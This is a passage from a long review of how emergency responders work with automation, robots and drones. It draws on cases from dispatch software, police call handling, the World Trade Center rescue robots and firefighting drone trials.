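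An airline crew had a similar misunderstanding in a flight simulator, after researchers introduced a fuel leak in one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge and asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer was working hard to keep the plane level, but he was succeeding and assumed the others knew about the leak, so he said no. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real.

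Sending every alert to both Ana and Ben would prevent the fall on the stairs, but it would also interrupt Ben on every call. Ana and Ben could repeat messages back to each other, but Klein, Feltovich and colleagues doubt that this generally works well, because people tend to spell out what they have understood only when they are already unsure. The researchers would rather people explain their purpose. If Ana had said that the man might be bleeding and must not walk, Ben would have fetched the carrying chair. The software could prompt Ana to tell Ben, so that the crew would still coordinate by talking.

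### Teammate or tool?

Ana assumed that Ben knew because a partner in the same flat normally would. Critics of the teammate model think people will make similar assumptions about machines, with less justification. Griffith argues in *AI Gives You Superpowers, but it's not Robin to Your Batman* that calling AI a teammate creates expectations it cannot meet. This concern is worth taking seriously because, as Klein, Woods and colleagues point out, people often predict their colleagues by asking what they themselves would think, which seldom works with a machine. A firefighter who thinks of a robot as a colleague may assume it would report a sagging ceiling, even if it has no sensor pointing upwards.

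Another objection concerns responsibility. A human partner can answer for a mistake, but even Lou and colleagues, who want people to treat AI as a team member, accept that AI cannot be entirely responsible for its actions. Calling software a "teammate" could suggest that it shares the blame with a paramedic who may carry all of it.

Sarkar (2023) argues that describing AI as a collaborator takes credit away from the people whose labour makes it work, and that "tool" or "instrument" is more accurate and fairer. In emergency services, those people could include the call handlers and crews whose records train the software.

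The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the teammate idea also leads to worse designs. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he examines how the urge to make machines seem human holds back their development. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the University of Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Lab, describes the alternative of combining a high level of automation with a high level of human control. A drone that steadies itself for its pilot already does this.

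Lou and colleagues argue that people who treat AI as a fixed tool leave much of its ability unused. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, also want machines to act as teammates, not just tools. Their position is most convincing for machines that act on their own initiative. A search robot that takes another route because a corridor is blocked has changed what the crew should do next, so it needs to report the change. A designer who thinks of the robot as a tool might forget this. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the tool-or-teammate debate unproductive and prefer to call the machine a "sidekick".

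The two views have much in common in practice. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue that people need to see what automation is doing and will do next, and to be able to redirect it easily. This advice applies equally to tools. The teammate model also requires the machine to infer what people know and intend. In Ana and Ben's case, a machine teammate would infer that Ben had not heard the warning and tell him. If it inferred wrongly, neither of them would notice. A loudspeaker in the room needs no inference, and each partner can hear that the other has been told. For emergency equipment, it is therefore safer to design a good tool first and add functions that model the crew only where trials show that they improve coordination.

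### Measuring coordination

Trials of that kind would have to differ from most earlier research. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous machines, most of which were done in laboratories and had limited relevance to real settings. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) reported that researchers also had no agreed set of measures for success.

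*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a game in teams of two or three that included a machine. The rules barred talking, so players had to infer what the machine would do from its moves and, in teams of three, work out the other person's intentions too. Afterwards they rated the team's fluency, trust, balance of work and satisfaction, along with their own workload.

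The three-member game resembles an ambulance crew with a machine, since each person has to interpret a partner and the machine at once. But the game moved on only after everyone had chosen an action. This kept the machine's speed from giving it an advantage, but also removed the time pressure that makes wordless coordination valuable in an emergency. Ratings can also mislead, since Ana and Ben might have rated their teamwork highly until they reached the stairs.

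*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines the structure of teams that analyse data, evaluating a shared memory and approval points where work waits for a human decision. The human members are simulated, which makes it practical to compare many arrangements, but the experiment cannot show whether real partners would stop noticing each other's needs once they had a shared record to rely on.

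*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sets out to assess common ground itself. It cites a 2024 meta-analysis which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone (*T* was below the larger of *H* and *M*, in the earlier notation), especially when making decisions. Poor common ground may be part of the reason, but we can't tell this from a team's final score, because people may also have followed bad advice or rejected good advice.

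Hou and colleagues plan to test their own prototypes in training and simulations. An experiment based on Ana and Ben's call would suit that setting. Pairs of regular partners and pairs of strangers would treat the same simulated patient, and the alert would go to one earpiece, to both, or to a loudspeaker. Researchers would pause the simulation without warning and ask each partner separately what was wrong with the patient and what the other was about to do. They would also count how often one partner had the right equipment ready before the other asked for it.

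## How should designers divide the work between responders and machines?

Designers have to decide which parts of the work the machine will do, and how much control people will keep over those parts, before they choose between an earpiece and a loudspeaker.

Engineers have often described the division of work between people and machines as a level of automation. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels. At the lowest, a person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest, the computer acts without human involvement.

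A single level of automation is too crude a description for most systems, because a machine may do a lot of one part of a job and little of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore gives each of four stages its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Ambulance dispatch software might collect every vehicle's position and calculate travel times, then suggest a vehicle but leave the dispatcher to choose and send one. Automation is then high for the first two stages, medium for the choice and low for the action.

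This vocabulary helps a designer say exactly what a machine will do, but it is less useful for predicting how well people will work with the machine. Suppose the last recorded position of one ambulance is ten minutes old. The dispatcher choosing which ambulance to send needs to know that, but two systems with identical levels of automation could differ in whether they show it. Parasuraman and colleagues recognised that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, but a level of automation does not describe that change.

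Some engineers have tried to solve this by letting the level of automation shift during the work, so that the machine does more when the person is busy. The designer then has to work out what should shift and when, and how each shift will affect everyone else. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning report that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, models based on levels of automation were of little use for predicting performance. By 2000, Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

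### Designing around dependence

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) ask how the people and machines doing a job depend on each other, rather than who should do each task. Dependence is "hard" when the job can't go ahead without help, as when a blind person relies on a guide dog to get around. Using the dog creates a new dependence, because the owner now has to tell it where to go. Dependence is "soft" when help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when a colleague warns you to watch your step. Johnson and colleagues suspect that handling soft dependence well often separates great teams from good ones.

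To support either kind, a design needs observability, predictability and directability. These match three of the demands on a machine teammate (showing its state, behaving predictably and taking direction), but here they apply to the people as well. Johnson and colleagues do not recommend maximizing them, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

Suppose a walker is missing on a moor at night, and a pilot has a drone with an ordinary camera and a thermal one. To apply the method, the designer first breaks the search into subtasks and lists what each requires, such as knowledge, a sensor or battery power. For each subtask, the designer then names one party as the performer and the others as supporters, and gives each party a colour.

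A performer is coloured green if able to do the subtask, yellow if able but not fully reliable, orange if only partly able, and red if unable. A supporter is coloured green if help from the supporter would save time, yellow if it would improve reliability, orange if the performer cannot do the subtask without it, and red if the supporter cannot help.

| Subtask | Drone as performer | Pilot as supporter | What the design must provide |
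|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to search first | Orange: can map how far a walker might have gone, but lacks what the family told the police | Orange: has to supply those facts | A way to mark likely places on the drone's map |
| Fly the search pattern | Green: covers the ground in even strips | Green: can save time by skipping fields that others have searched | A display of the planned route and a way to change it |
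| Notice a warm shape | Yellow: misses some people under trees | Yellow: may see a shape that the software missed | The live thermal picture as well as the software's alerts |
| Tell whether it is the walker | Yellow: sometimes mistakes a sheep for a person | Yellow: can check a close-up | A drone that always circles after an alert until the pilot has looked |
| Give first aid | Red: cannot do it | Red: cannot help from the controls | The walker's position, sent to a ground crew |

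The designer then swaps the roles and fills in the table again. A pilot steering by hand would probably leave gaps between the strips, so the designer marks the pilot yellow as the performer of that subtask. The drone could help by shading the ground its camera has covered. Supporting both arrangements takes more work, but the search can continue if the automatic flying goes wrong.

The table shows that identifying the walker depends on how the drone flies, so it would not be enough to give the searching to the drone and the identification to the pilot. If the drone sends a cropped picture and flies on, the pilot can't see whether the shape moves or whether there is a tent beside it. By the time the pilot asks for another look, the drone may be half a kilometre away.

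Each solution can create a new problem, so the last step is to build the chosen features and go through the table again. For example, circling uses up the battery, and the drone may have to turn back before it finishes the pattern, so the pilot needs to see how much of the moor it can still cover. The ratings also need testing, because a drone rated yellow for noticing people on a clear night may need an orange rating in fog.

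### A robot that could not check its own grip

Johnson and colleagues used this method in a 2013 DARPA competition to encourage the development of robots that could help in disasters. The teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle and connect a hose to a spigot. DARPA limited the data that operators could exchange with the robot, to encourage autonomy, and delayed the connection by at least half a second.

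The team decided early not to write software for recognising the hose, since the operator could do that at a glance. But with a half-second delay, no operator could help the robot keep its balance, so the team put a large part of its effort into making the walking software reliable.

Picking up the hose was harder to divide between the operator and the robot. The team first recorded a successful attempt as a script for the robot to replay. This failed repeatedly because the robot did not always position its hand correctly and could not check its grip, and the script did not let the operator check it either. Playing the script one step at a time let the operator see a mistake coming, but the operator could respond only by abandoning the script and writing another. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip a step.

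During the five hose runs in the competition, the team used 50 scripts. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time by trying again or doing the task another way. The team also kept a slow, old-fashioned way of moving the robot's arm one joint at a time. It accounted for about 1 per cent of the arm commands, but Johnson and colleagues think they would have failed three of the runs without it.

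They won the competition with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runners-up, even though their robot fell 12 times. The teams also differed in their engineers, operators and walking software, so the method may not explain the whole margin. The history of the script is better evidence, since the same team tried several designs on the same task. But the successful design needed an operator to pause the scripts nine times and correct them seven times in an average run, and an incident commander at a house fire may have nobody to spare for that.

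### Useful and wasted effort in police calls

The same problem arises in call handling, where no robot is involved. In *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*, Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon (2026) used the critical decision method to interview four experienced call handlers from West Midlands Police in England. They wanted to separate effort that improves a handler's decisions ("cognitive value") from effort that only burdens the handler ("cognitive pain").

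All four handlers described the same routine. They talk to the caller, choose a "log type" such as robbery or missing person, and check the police systems for any history. They then assess the risk, give the call one of five grades, from a Priority 1 emergency down to a matter that needs no visit, and pass it to dispatch.

To choose a log type, a handler has to remember which types exist and judge which one fits. One handler said "half the people in the room won't remember" the log type for unlawful encampments. Remembering it does nothing for the caller, and software could easily list the likely types. But the handler's judgement about which type fits affects the rest of the call, because the log type determines which form appears and therefore what the handler asks next. For example, a caller who reports being beaten up has described an assault, but if the attacker was a brother or a parent,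 the handler would probably log it as a domestic incident.

Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon conclude that software for diagnosing emergencies would add little in most cases. The call handlers said they usually knew how to grade an emergency within the first minute. One had given a call the top grade immediately because of the shouting in the background. The software could also make it harder for handlers to justify their decisions, which they are required to do.

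Confirming the caller's location, which every call requires, seems more routine, and the researchers expect automation to help a great deal with it. When the phone's location data is imprecise, the handler searches several systems by hand, which takes time and attention away from a frightened caller. Software could search them all at once and show the handler what it found.

The researchers conclude from these cases that automation has more potential when uncertainty is low, and that when uncertainty is high, technology should support the handler's reasoning instead of replacing it.

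How to divide the work depends on what is uncertain. During a location check, the handler knows which systems to search, so the method is certain, but the caller's location may be unknown. Software that follows the same method can still find two addresses, perhaps because the caller moved last month. If it shows only the likelier one, it may send officers to the wrong house. It makes sense to automate the searching and leave the handler to resolve any disagreement, ideally by asking the caller.

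Obvious emergencies create another difficulty. If they really are obvious, their uncertainty is low, and the rule on its own would favour automating them. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon have good reason to leave them to the handlers, who already deal with them quickly, so uncertainty cannot be the only test. A designer also has to ask how much a machine would improve on the person and how bad its mistakes would be.

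The rule is harder to apply to subtle emergencies. Suppose a woman rings 999 and pretends to order a pizza because the man who has been threatening her is in the room. The uncertainty is high, so under the rule her safety should depend on the handler's reasoning, but handlers are also most likely to misjudge this kind of call. The researchers recommend software to help with less obvious emergencies, provided that experts identify the meaningful cues.

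That condition may be too strict, because experts may never have learned about the calls they got wrong. Comparing recordings with what officers later found could reveal cues that no expert has named. Software that detects these cues would have to monitor every call, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones are subtle. Real cases are so rare that most of its alerts would probably be false, so it would need to suggest something quick and harmless, such as a question the caller can safely answer with yes or no.

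Designers also can't assume that newcomers recognise emergencies within a minute. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon deliberately chose experienced handlers, and they accept that technology could be particularly useful to less experienced staff, since control rooms find it hard to keep people. A grade suggested by software that would only distract a veteran might stop a newcomer from underrating a call, but the newcomer is also less able to tell when the suggestion is wrong. One compromise is to have new staff enter their own grade first and show them the software's only if it is higher.

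As in the fireground study, the researchers did not check how often the experts' first impressions were right. They also used uncertainty to identify the valuable thinking, so their results can't confirm that such thinking leads to better outcomes.

They also suggest software that learns which searches handlers make in different situations and runs them automatically. This would save time, but a handler who looks through a caller's history may notice something that prompts a new question. Before automating those searches, a force could find out how often that happens.

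### London, 1992

In October 1992 the London Ambulance Service gave software a much larger share of the decisions by introducing a dispatch system that was supposed to choose which ambulance went to which call. After the system broke down, the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, explained the failure to Parliament and said that the system had cost £1.5 million to install and could greatly improve the service (Hansard, 1992).

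The system went into full use on 26 October. Over the next 48 hours, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, some calls disappeared and an answering machine picked up others. More than one ambulance turned up at the same incident, while people elsewhere waited several hours. After a second failure within ten days, the staff went back to pen and paper.

South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes the decision to rely only on the computer's allocations as "a high risk move". Someone allocating ambulances by hand can radio a crew whose reported position looks wrong, or pick a different vehicle. The service also rearranged its control room at the same time. According to btw.media's account of the inquiry's findings, this removed the paper records and personal contacts that staff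 were used to relying on to correct mistakes.

The system also received unreliable reports of where the ambulances were and what they were doing, and its communications links were limited. When the data was incomplete, the software produced more exception messages about problems it could not resolve, and staff had to work through these while new calls kept coming in.

Faults in the system's design and in how the service used it combined to cause the delays on those first two days. As btw.media points out, the computer did not fail in the narrow technical sense. In the second failure, on 4 November, a minor programming error did crash the system, and the service had not tested its backup properly.

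Managers allowed all this to happen by putting the system into use although it was incomplete and had known technical problems. In a radio interview summarised by Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993), Don Page, who led the inquiry, criticised the rushed timetable, the lack of training and the managers' failure to listen to staff. When Bottomley reported the findings to Parliament, she spoke of failures "on all sides" (Hansard, 1993).

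The harm had so many causes that nobody can say how much came from taking the choice away from staff. Accurate positions might have made the automatic allocations acceptable. Staff who were free to overrule the computer might still have struggled, because they would have had the same bad data and too many messages. Discretion only helps people who have the information and time to use it. It also could not have prevented the programming error, though pen and paper did let the service carry on.

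The failure is therefore a better argument against the way London divided the work than against computer dispatch in general. Like the team that first scripted the robot's grasp, the service automated a sequence that could go wrong and left people with few ways to notice or correct errors. Dispatching by hand has its own limits, since a person can't easily compare travel times for every ambulance in a large city, and Page himself wanted services to introduce computer dispatch in stages and in partnership with staff.

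### Non-emergency lines and empty chairs

Some emergency centres in the United States now use AI voice agents to answer their non-emergency lines. These agents can ask about a noisy party or an abandoned car, fill in a report, and transfer the call to a person if they detect something urgent. This divides the work by type of call, which seems safer than letting software send ambulances.

But callers choose which number to ring, and some choose wrongly. A man with mild chest pain may avoid the emergency number because he doesn't want to bother anyone. The agent therefore has to recognise emergencies, including subtle ones, possibly with no experienced handler listening.

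Suppose, for illustration, that a centre gets 1,000 non-emergency calls a day, and 20 of them turn out to be emergencies. The agent transfers 19 of the 20 and misses one. It also deals with 600 ordinary calls that would each have taken a handler five minutes, which frees 50 hours of staff time a day.

Whether one missed emergency a day is worse than the alternative depends on how many the centre would miss without the agent. A centre with plenty of experienced handlers may miss almost none. If a third of the handler positions are unstaffed, though, some of the 20 callers will give up before anyone answers, and people ringing the emergency line may have to wait as well. This is the strongest case for wider automation. An experienced handler may well be better than the agent, but many centres can't hire or keep enough of them, so the alternative to the agent is often a queue. Any comparison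 of the agent with an ideal handler should also count the emergencies among callers left waiting.

The same shortage is a weaker argument for letting software answer emergency calls, because a mistake there is more likely to be fatal and a caller may need someone to calm them down. A service could first use the 50 hours to move handlers to the emergency line and automate their location searches. If callers still had to wait for a handler, an agent that took down the address in the meantime could be better than a recorded message.

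A few safeguards would limit the damage from a missed emergency on the non-emergency line. Callers should be able to reach a person at any time by asking. The agent should transfer doubtful calls as well as clear emergencies, and pass on what the caller has already said so the handler doesn't have to start again. The centre should also have people check a sample of the calls the agent completed, because its own records would list a missed emergency as an ordinary call.

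### Assistants that propose tactics

Designers disagree about how proactive a machine assistant for the incident commander should be. In *FAR*, Schrön, Heisel and Pfleging propose a firefighter assistant robot that would stand near the commander and combine drone footage, sensor readings and radio traffic into a live model of the scene. The assistant could also be smart glasses or a voice. It would list the most urgent problems and most likely hazards, suggest tactics and discuss them with the commander, who would make every decision. The assistant is still a concept, with no prototype or trial.

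Their example is a highway accident involving a truck carrying hazardous cargo. The commander plans to catch the leaking liquid in a portable basin, and the assistant suggests sealing the tank instead. When the commander objects that they have nothing to seal it with, the assistant replies that one of the fire engines carries wooden wedges and that a four-centimetre one would fit best.

The most valuable part of this exchange is the fact about the wedges. A commander who knew about them could have thought of sealing the tank without any tactical advice. Whether to seal it is harder to decide, because it could mean sending a firefighter right up to the leak, and the commander may know that the crew has never used a wedge.

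Schrön and colleagues have already built less intrusive apps that show firefighters where to find water, look up a crashed car's rescue sheet from its licence plate, give information on hazardous substances and help monitor people wearing breathing apparatus. Fire brigades across the German states of Saxony and Thuringia use them. This does not prove that the apps improve the response, but it shows that brigades have been willing to adopt them, whereas nobody yet knows whether a commander would tolerate a robot that argues.

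An aid that gives information only on request has a serious weakness, because people have to know what to ask. Kern and colleagues describe the 2016 explosion at the BASF chemical works in Ludwigshafen, Germany, where responders had to choose access routes and set danger zones before they fully understood the substances and processes involved. A reference app helps only if somebody thinks to open it. An assistant that automatically alerted responders to the contents of a nearby pipeline could help them change the plan in time.

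An assistant could therefore reasonably interrupt with a few facts about serious hazards but hold its tactical suggestions until someone asks for them. Schrön and colleagues expect commanders to need extra time for these suggestions, and commanders are more likely to have that time on the third day of an oil fire than in the first minutes of a house fire. This approach also fits the ambulance study's proposal that software should require less attention as a case becomes more urgent, except when it gives a critical warning.

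Schrön and colleagues also want to find out whether the assistant should use persuasion and negotiation, as a human colleague might. This is risky because if the assistant were both persuasive and wrong, the commander would lose time arguing with it or follow bad advice. At Grenfell, Secrett's warning about the jet of water was useful because he gave a reason that Dowden could judge. An assistant can also give its reasons and the readings behind them without pressing the commander to agree.

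The proposed controls would at least make it easy to disagree with the assistant, because the commander could accept or reject each item on the list with large physical buttons usable in firefighting gloves. An uncorrected mistake about the situation would carry over into the assessment of hazards and then into the tactics. Another button would restart the system by erasing everything it had recorded, which would be useful between exercises or after a fault. If someone pressed it during a real incident, the assistant would lose every earlier radio message, including any report of a missing firefighter. The assistant would have to make this loss obvious, so that the commander did not take a short list of hazards to mean that the scene was safe.

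## What have robots and drones shown when responders use them?

The firefighter assistant robot is only a design, but responders have been sending other robots into collapsed buildings since 11 September 2001. The first robots reached the World Trade Center in New York that evening, in what seems to have been the first use of robots for urban search and rescue. The newly formed Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR) coordinated four teams, and the roboticist Robin Murphy led the one from the University of South Florida. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) reviews the first ten days, when rescuers still hoped to find survivors.

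### Robots in the rubble

The towers had collapsed into a dense pile of steel. Most of the openings were less than a metre wide, and some were still on fire. Search dogs could not pick up a scent there. A camera on a pole could see only about two metres in, and many of these cameras melted in the first hours. The robots went 5 to 20 metres in. Most were the size of a shoebox and took more than two minutes to cover ten metres. They found many sets of remains but no survivors. They also looked for the quickest way to dig down to the basement, where people might still have been alive.

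Rescue teams called out the robots on eight shifts but used them on only four, mainly because human searchers often spent a whole 12-hour shift waiting for permission to go onto the pile. On those four shifts, the robots inspected eight openings. The other reasons for not using robots had little to do with their abilities. To get to the site, a robot had to fit in the luggage bay of a bus or on a seat. Many teams had never heard of rescue robots and expected the big machines that bomb squads use. Teams also turned down a more mobile robot, the PackBot, because it was obviously a prototype.

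On one shift, a crane uncovered three tunnels, and the searchers had 20 minutes before the cranes had to start work again. A rescuer could have crawled in, but getting the safety permit would have taken more than 20 minutes, so the team sent in a larger, faster robot instead. The robot didn't have to search as well as a person, because no person could have gone in in time.

The robots often sank into the loose paper that filled most of the openings, and something blocked the camera for an average of 18 per cent of each run. The operators missed several sets of remains because the pictures were so hard to interpret. Murphy is open about these problems, but her conclusion that the robots performed all their tasks well is generous, and she was assessing a response that she had helped to run.

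The small robots got their power and signals through a cable, which tangled but also served as a safety line on steep drops. The only robot the teams lost in the rubble was wireless. It lost its signal and had no software to make it move and find the signal again. A communication cable failure also stranded a Japanese robot called Quince in a reactor building at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011.

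### Two people for one robot

People steered all the World Trade Center robots by remote control. Researchers had demonstrated autonomous search software in competitions, but none of it ran on a robot tough enough for real rubble. The sensors it needed were about as big as a coffee maker, too large for a robot the size of a shoebox. Sensors have since shrunk, so their size is less of an obstacle today.

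*Up from the Rubble* suggests that a lack of situation awareness may be a longer-lasting problem. It draws on the responses to the World Trade Center attack, Hurricane Charley and the La Conchita mudslide, along with nine realistic exercises, and concludes that situation awareness, not navigation, is the main obstacle to robot autonomy. Two operators working together were nine times more likely to find a victim than one operator alone. Since the robots found no survivors in New York, this figure probably comes mostly from the exercises. A small number of finds can also produce a ratio that large, so it is less certain how much a second operator helps than that one does help.

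The advantage makes sense because operating a search robot involves two different jobs. One person has to get the robot down a vertical drop without tangling its line, while the other studies the picture to judge whether a grey shape could be a hand. Field research also found that operators with a better grasp of the robot's surroundings talked to their teammates more about how to search. Talking may have improved their understanding, or they may have had more to say because they understood more.

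Other specialists need the pictures too. In *Professor Robin Murphy*, an Uncrewed Systems interview about her career, Murphy says that freeing a trapped person takes ten hours on average. Engineers have to plan the rescue, and the victim needs the right drugs at the right moment, because suddenly removing the weight can cause fatal shock and kidney failure. An engineer may recognise that a beam is holding up the rubble when the robot's operator sees only debris. *Up from the Rubble* therefore recommends thinking less about how one person controls a robot and more about how a team of experts can use it to get information.

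Better automatic steering could free the operator to help study the camera images. But a robot that steers itself also controls where its camera points, so an expert who notices something odd needs to be able to stop it and look again.

### What a remote operator cannot feel

Working at a distance keeps a robot's operator safe but removes many of the cues that experienced responders rely on. The table compares some of these cues with what the small robots in New York could detect.

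| Cue | How a responder might use it | What the small robots detected | What a newer robot could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | A captain noticed that a room was too hot for the fire he could see | Nothing | A thermometer or thermal camera |
| Sound | The same captain noticed that the room was unusually quiet | Sound, through two-way audio | Microphones that show where a sound comes from |
| Feel of a surface | An officer felt that a factory roof was spongy | Nothing, not even tilt | A tilt sensor, which measures slope but not springiness |
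| Smell | A firefighter smells leaking fuel | Nothing | Detectors for particular gases |

Adding sensors would recover only part of what the operator loses. The captain above the basement fire reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the quiet and how little effect the water had. A robot could measure all three, but the operator might see them on separate screens or overlook one. Designers also have to choose in advance which cues to measure, so a robot may miss an unexpected cue that a person in the room could notice.

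A robot's camera is also a poor substitute for being there. The robots filmed from a few inches above the ground, which made it hard to judge size and distance. The larger robot in New York, the Solem, projected a grid of laser light ahead to help its operator estimate depth, but it had no two-way audio.

Responders still report similar problems. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, surveyed 22 responders in eight countries. The responders listed missing sound, the lack of an all-round view, darkness and slow connections to sensors among the things that make a scene hard to understand. Only four said they currently received information through vibration, but 11 wanted to. A joystick that shook when a robot's tracks began to slip might give back a little of the feel of the ground, though the operator would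 have to learn what each kind of shaking meant.

Distance also has some advantages. An operator can stop the robot and think, replay the last minute of video or ask an engineer to look at it, none of which the captain in the burning house had time to do.

### What should a robot report?

Ruan and colleagues wanted to know whether responders would prefer a robot to interpret what it detects. They call the resulting labels and relationships "semantic information", as distinct from raw pictures and readings. For example, a robot might report "gas cylinder, six metres from the fire" as well as sending the video.

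The responders most wanted to know what kind of event they faced, where the people and hazards were, how far away objects were and which paths were open. One mentioned the distance to a gas tank. The less experienced responders, who mostly worked on the front line, concentrated on objects, locations and risks. Senior responders were more interested in risks and the wider situation, such as which medical centres were nearby. A robot should therefore send different reports to different responders. For example, the crew at the door may need the position of a gas cylinder, while the commander needs to know that an abandoned car is blocking the ambulance.

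Of the 22 responders, 21 wanted to see this information, and 19 also wanted sound. A reasonable design would give a short spoken alert for an urgent hazard, along with a timestamped picture from the robot that the crew can check. The timestamp matters because responders also complained that a safe area can quickly become dangerous.

The survey also asked how accurate the information would have to be. On average, the 20 people who gave figures would trust it at 74.6 per cent accuracy and find it useful at 67.8 per cent, so responders may be willing to use a report they don't fully trust, as they already do with a panicking caller's account. Another participant would accept any accuracy as long as the robot reported how reliable the information was.

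As with flashover alarms, though, engineers would need separate figures for missed hazards and false alarms. A robot that examined 50 objects, one of them a gas cylinder, and labelled them all as harmless would be 98 per cent accurate. The participants were also giving opinions on a questionnaire, and most already liked robots. Their opinions might change if a robot repeatedly sent them to the wrong room.

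### A drone that arrives before the crew

For *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024), Li, Katsiuba and colleagues had firefighters work with drones, whereas most research of this kind asks responders to imagine a machine. In autumn 2022, they added two drones to exercises at two volunteer fire departments in Switzerland. One exercise simulated a building fire with a smoke machine, and the other involved a real fire in a forest. Sixty-seven firefighters took part, along with 22 bystanders and six people playing victims.

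The larger drone flew ahead to confirm where the fire was, film the scene and speak to people through a loudspeaker. The smaller one searched for victims inside the building or among the trees. A drone officer stood beside the commander, watched the video on a tablet and passed on the important details.

A hidden operator controlled the drones, which only appeared to be autonomous. Researchers commonly use this technique to study how people react to a machine before anyone has built it. The trial therefore provides evidence about how firefighters respond to a drone that seems to act by itself, but not about whether software could fly one safely through smoke.

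The clearest benefit was speed. One minute after the alarm, the drones took off from a base 1,500 metres away, and Li and colleagues report that the drones could reach the scene 5 to 10 minutes before the firefighters. During that time the commander could look at the terrain and start assigning tasks. The lead was this long largely because the firefighters were volunteers who had to travel in after the alarm. At Grenfell, the first fire engines arrived about five minutes after the call, so a drone would have gained much less time there.

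The firefighters particularly liked the lights. When a drone found a victim, it hovered above them with its spotlight on, and the rescuers walked towards it. Li and colleagues point out that a light stays visible until the rescuers arrive, so they don't have to notice it at a particular moment. This makes it useful to a busy crew. The light shows only where the victim is, and the firefighters decide how to get there.

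The loudspeaker worked less well. At one point the drone told people to go along the fence while two groups were standing beside it, and neither knew which group it meant. Bystanders also wanted to know more about the fire before they would follow instructions from a drone, but the commander at the building fire wanted to limit what they were told because he thought details could cause panic.

The drone officer at the building fire struggled to pick out the important messages while doing everything else. Before the second exercise, the researchers changed the display to put essential messages first, and the firefighters there liked a pop-up that appeared when the drone found a victim. They also asked for a way to rewind and enlarge the video. Others wanted the drone's pictures to appear in the command software they already used. One exercise commander wanted the drone's system to include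 the water points marked on the department's maps, so it could suggest a good location for him to approve.

Many participants preferred semi-autonomous drones, which would offer options and leave the decision to a person. One firefighter worried that crews who got used to having a drone might say "the drone went looking and it didn't find anything" and not check for themselves.

A short calculation shows why that would be dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that someone is in the search area and *d* the chance that the drone would detect them. If it finds nobody, and assuming that it raises no false alarms, the chance that someone is still there is

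*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With invented figures of *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.8, a search that finds nobody reduces the chance that someone is there from 30 to about 8 per cent. If smoke lowers *d* to 0.5, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. The drone should therefore show which areas it could see properly, so that an officer can decide where to send a crew to look again.

Li and colleagues held 50 interviews, half of them with firefighters, commanders and drone officers. Only one of the two overall commanders gave an interview, so the trial offers limited evidence about the person with the hardest decisions to make. The firefighters said the drones helped them find victims faster. They may well be right, but the trial had no matching exercise without drones to compare search times.

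### Why some firefighters want a pilot in between

The Swiss drone officers operated a tablet and also decided what the commander needed to hear. *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, by Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, draws on interviews with Thai fire professionals, who often wanted a person in that role too, preferring updates from a dedicated drone pilot to relying only on an autonomous drone. One coordinator said that automatic alerts can be ambiguous, so the team asks the pilot to confirm them before acting. Another firefighter preferred a call from a person because an automated message "might omit crucial context".

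A commander can ask a pilot questions, which most alerts don't allow. If the drone detects a hot spot on a roof, the commander can ask whether it is growing or could be a ventilation outlet. An experienced pilot may also mention something the commander did not know to ask about. But some of the preference for a pilot may come from unfamiliarity and could weaken as crews get to know a reliable system. Boonyard and colleagues do not say how many of their interviewees held this view.

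The main argument against relying on a pilot is that many fire services cannot spare one. Weidinger, Schlauderer and Overhage, in *The Good, the Bad and the Indispensable*, interviewed 21 members of seven German fire departments. All 21 thought drones would give them more information, but 14 objected to the number of staff needed. One asked for a drone that he could put on the ground and give a destination and altitude, and that would then fly there by itself and send back pictures.

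The German and Thai firefighters' requests are compatible. Software could do most of the flying while one trained person interprets the pictures and talks to the commander, so a second person might not be needed.

Only two of the German interviewees mentioned information overload from drones, although it was a recurring complaint in the Swiss trial. Differences between the countries or the questions could explain this. It may also be hard to predict how distracting live video will be before using it to command a fire response. Another German interviewee said that when he sends in a firefighter, he can only hear what the firefighter reports, while a drone would give him his own live picture. But a good firefighter's report is short because the firefighter has already decided what matters, and with drone video someone else has to make that decision.

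### From machine to pilot and back

If software flies the drone most of the time, the pilot needs a safe way to take over. Adjustable autonomy means that people and machines can change who controls a function during the work. Boonyard and colleagues warn that automated systems may detect a problem without making clear that a person should take control. They propose displaying the system's confidence, counting down before a change of control, and using warnings that combine sight, sound and touch. They have not tested these proposals together at a fire.

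In a hypothetical example of a handover, a drone circles a burning warehouse automatically while its pilot, Mai, studies the thermal image.

1. Smoke makes the drone's estimate of its position unreliable. It stops and hovers. Mai's controller vibrates, and a voice says, "Position uncertain. Climbing in ten seconds unless you take over."
2. Mai presses a button. The screen confirms that she is flying, and the drone stays still until she moves the stick.
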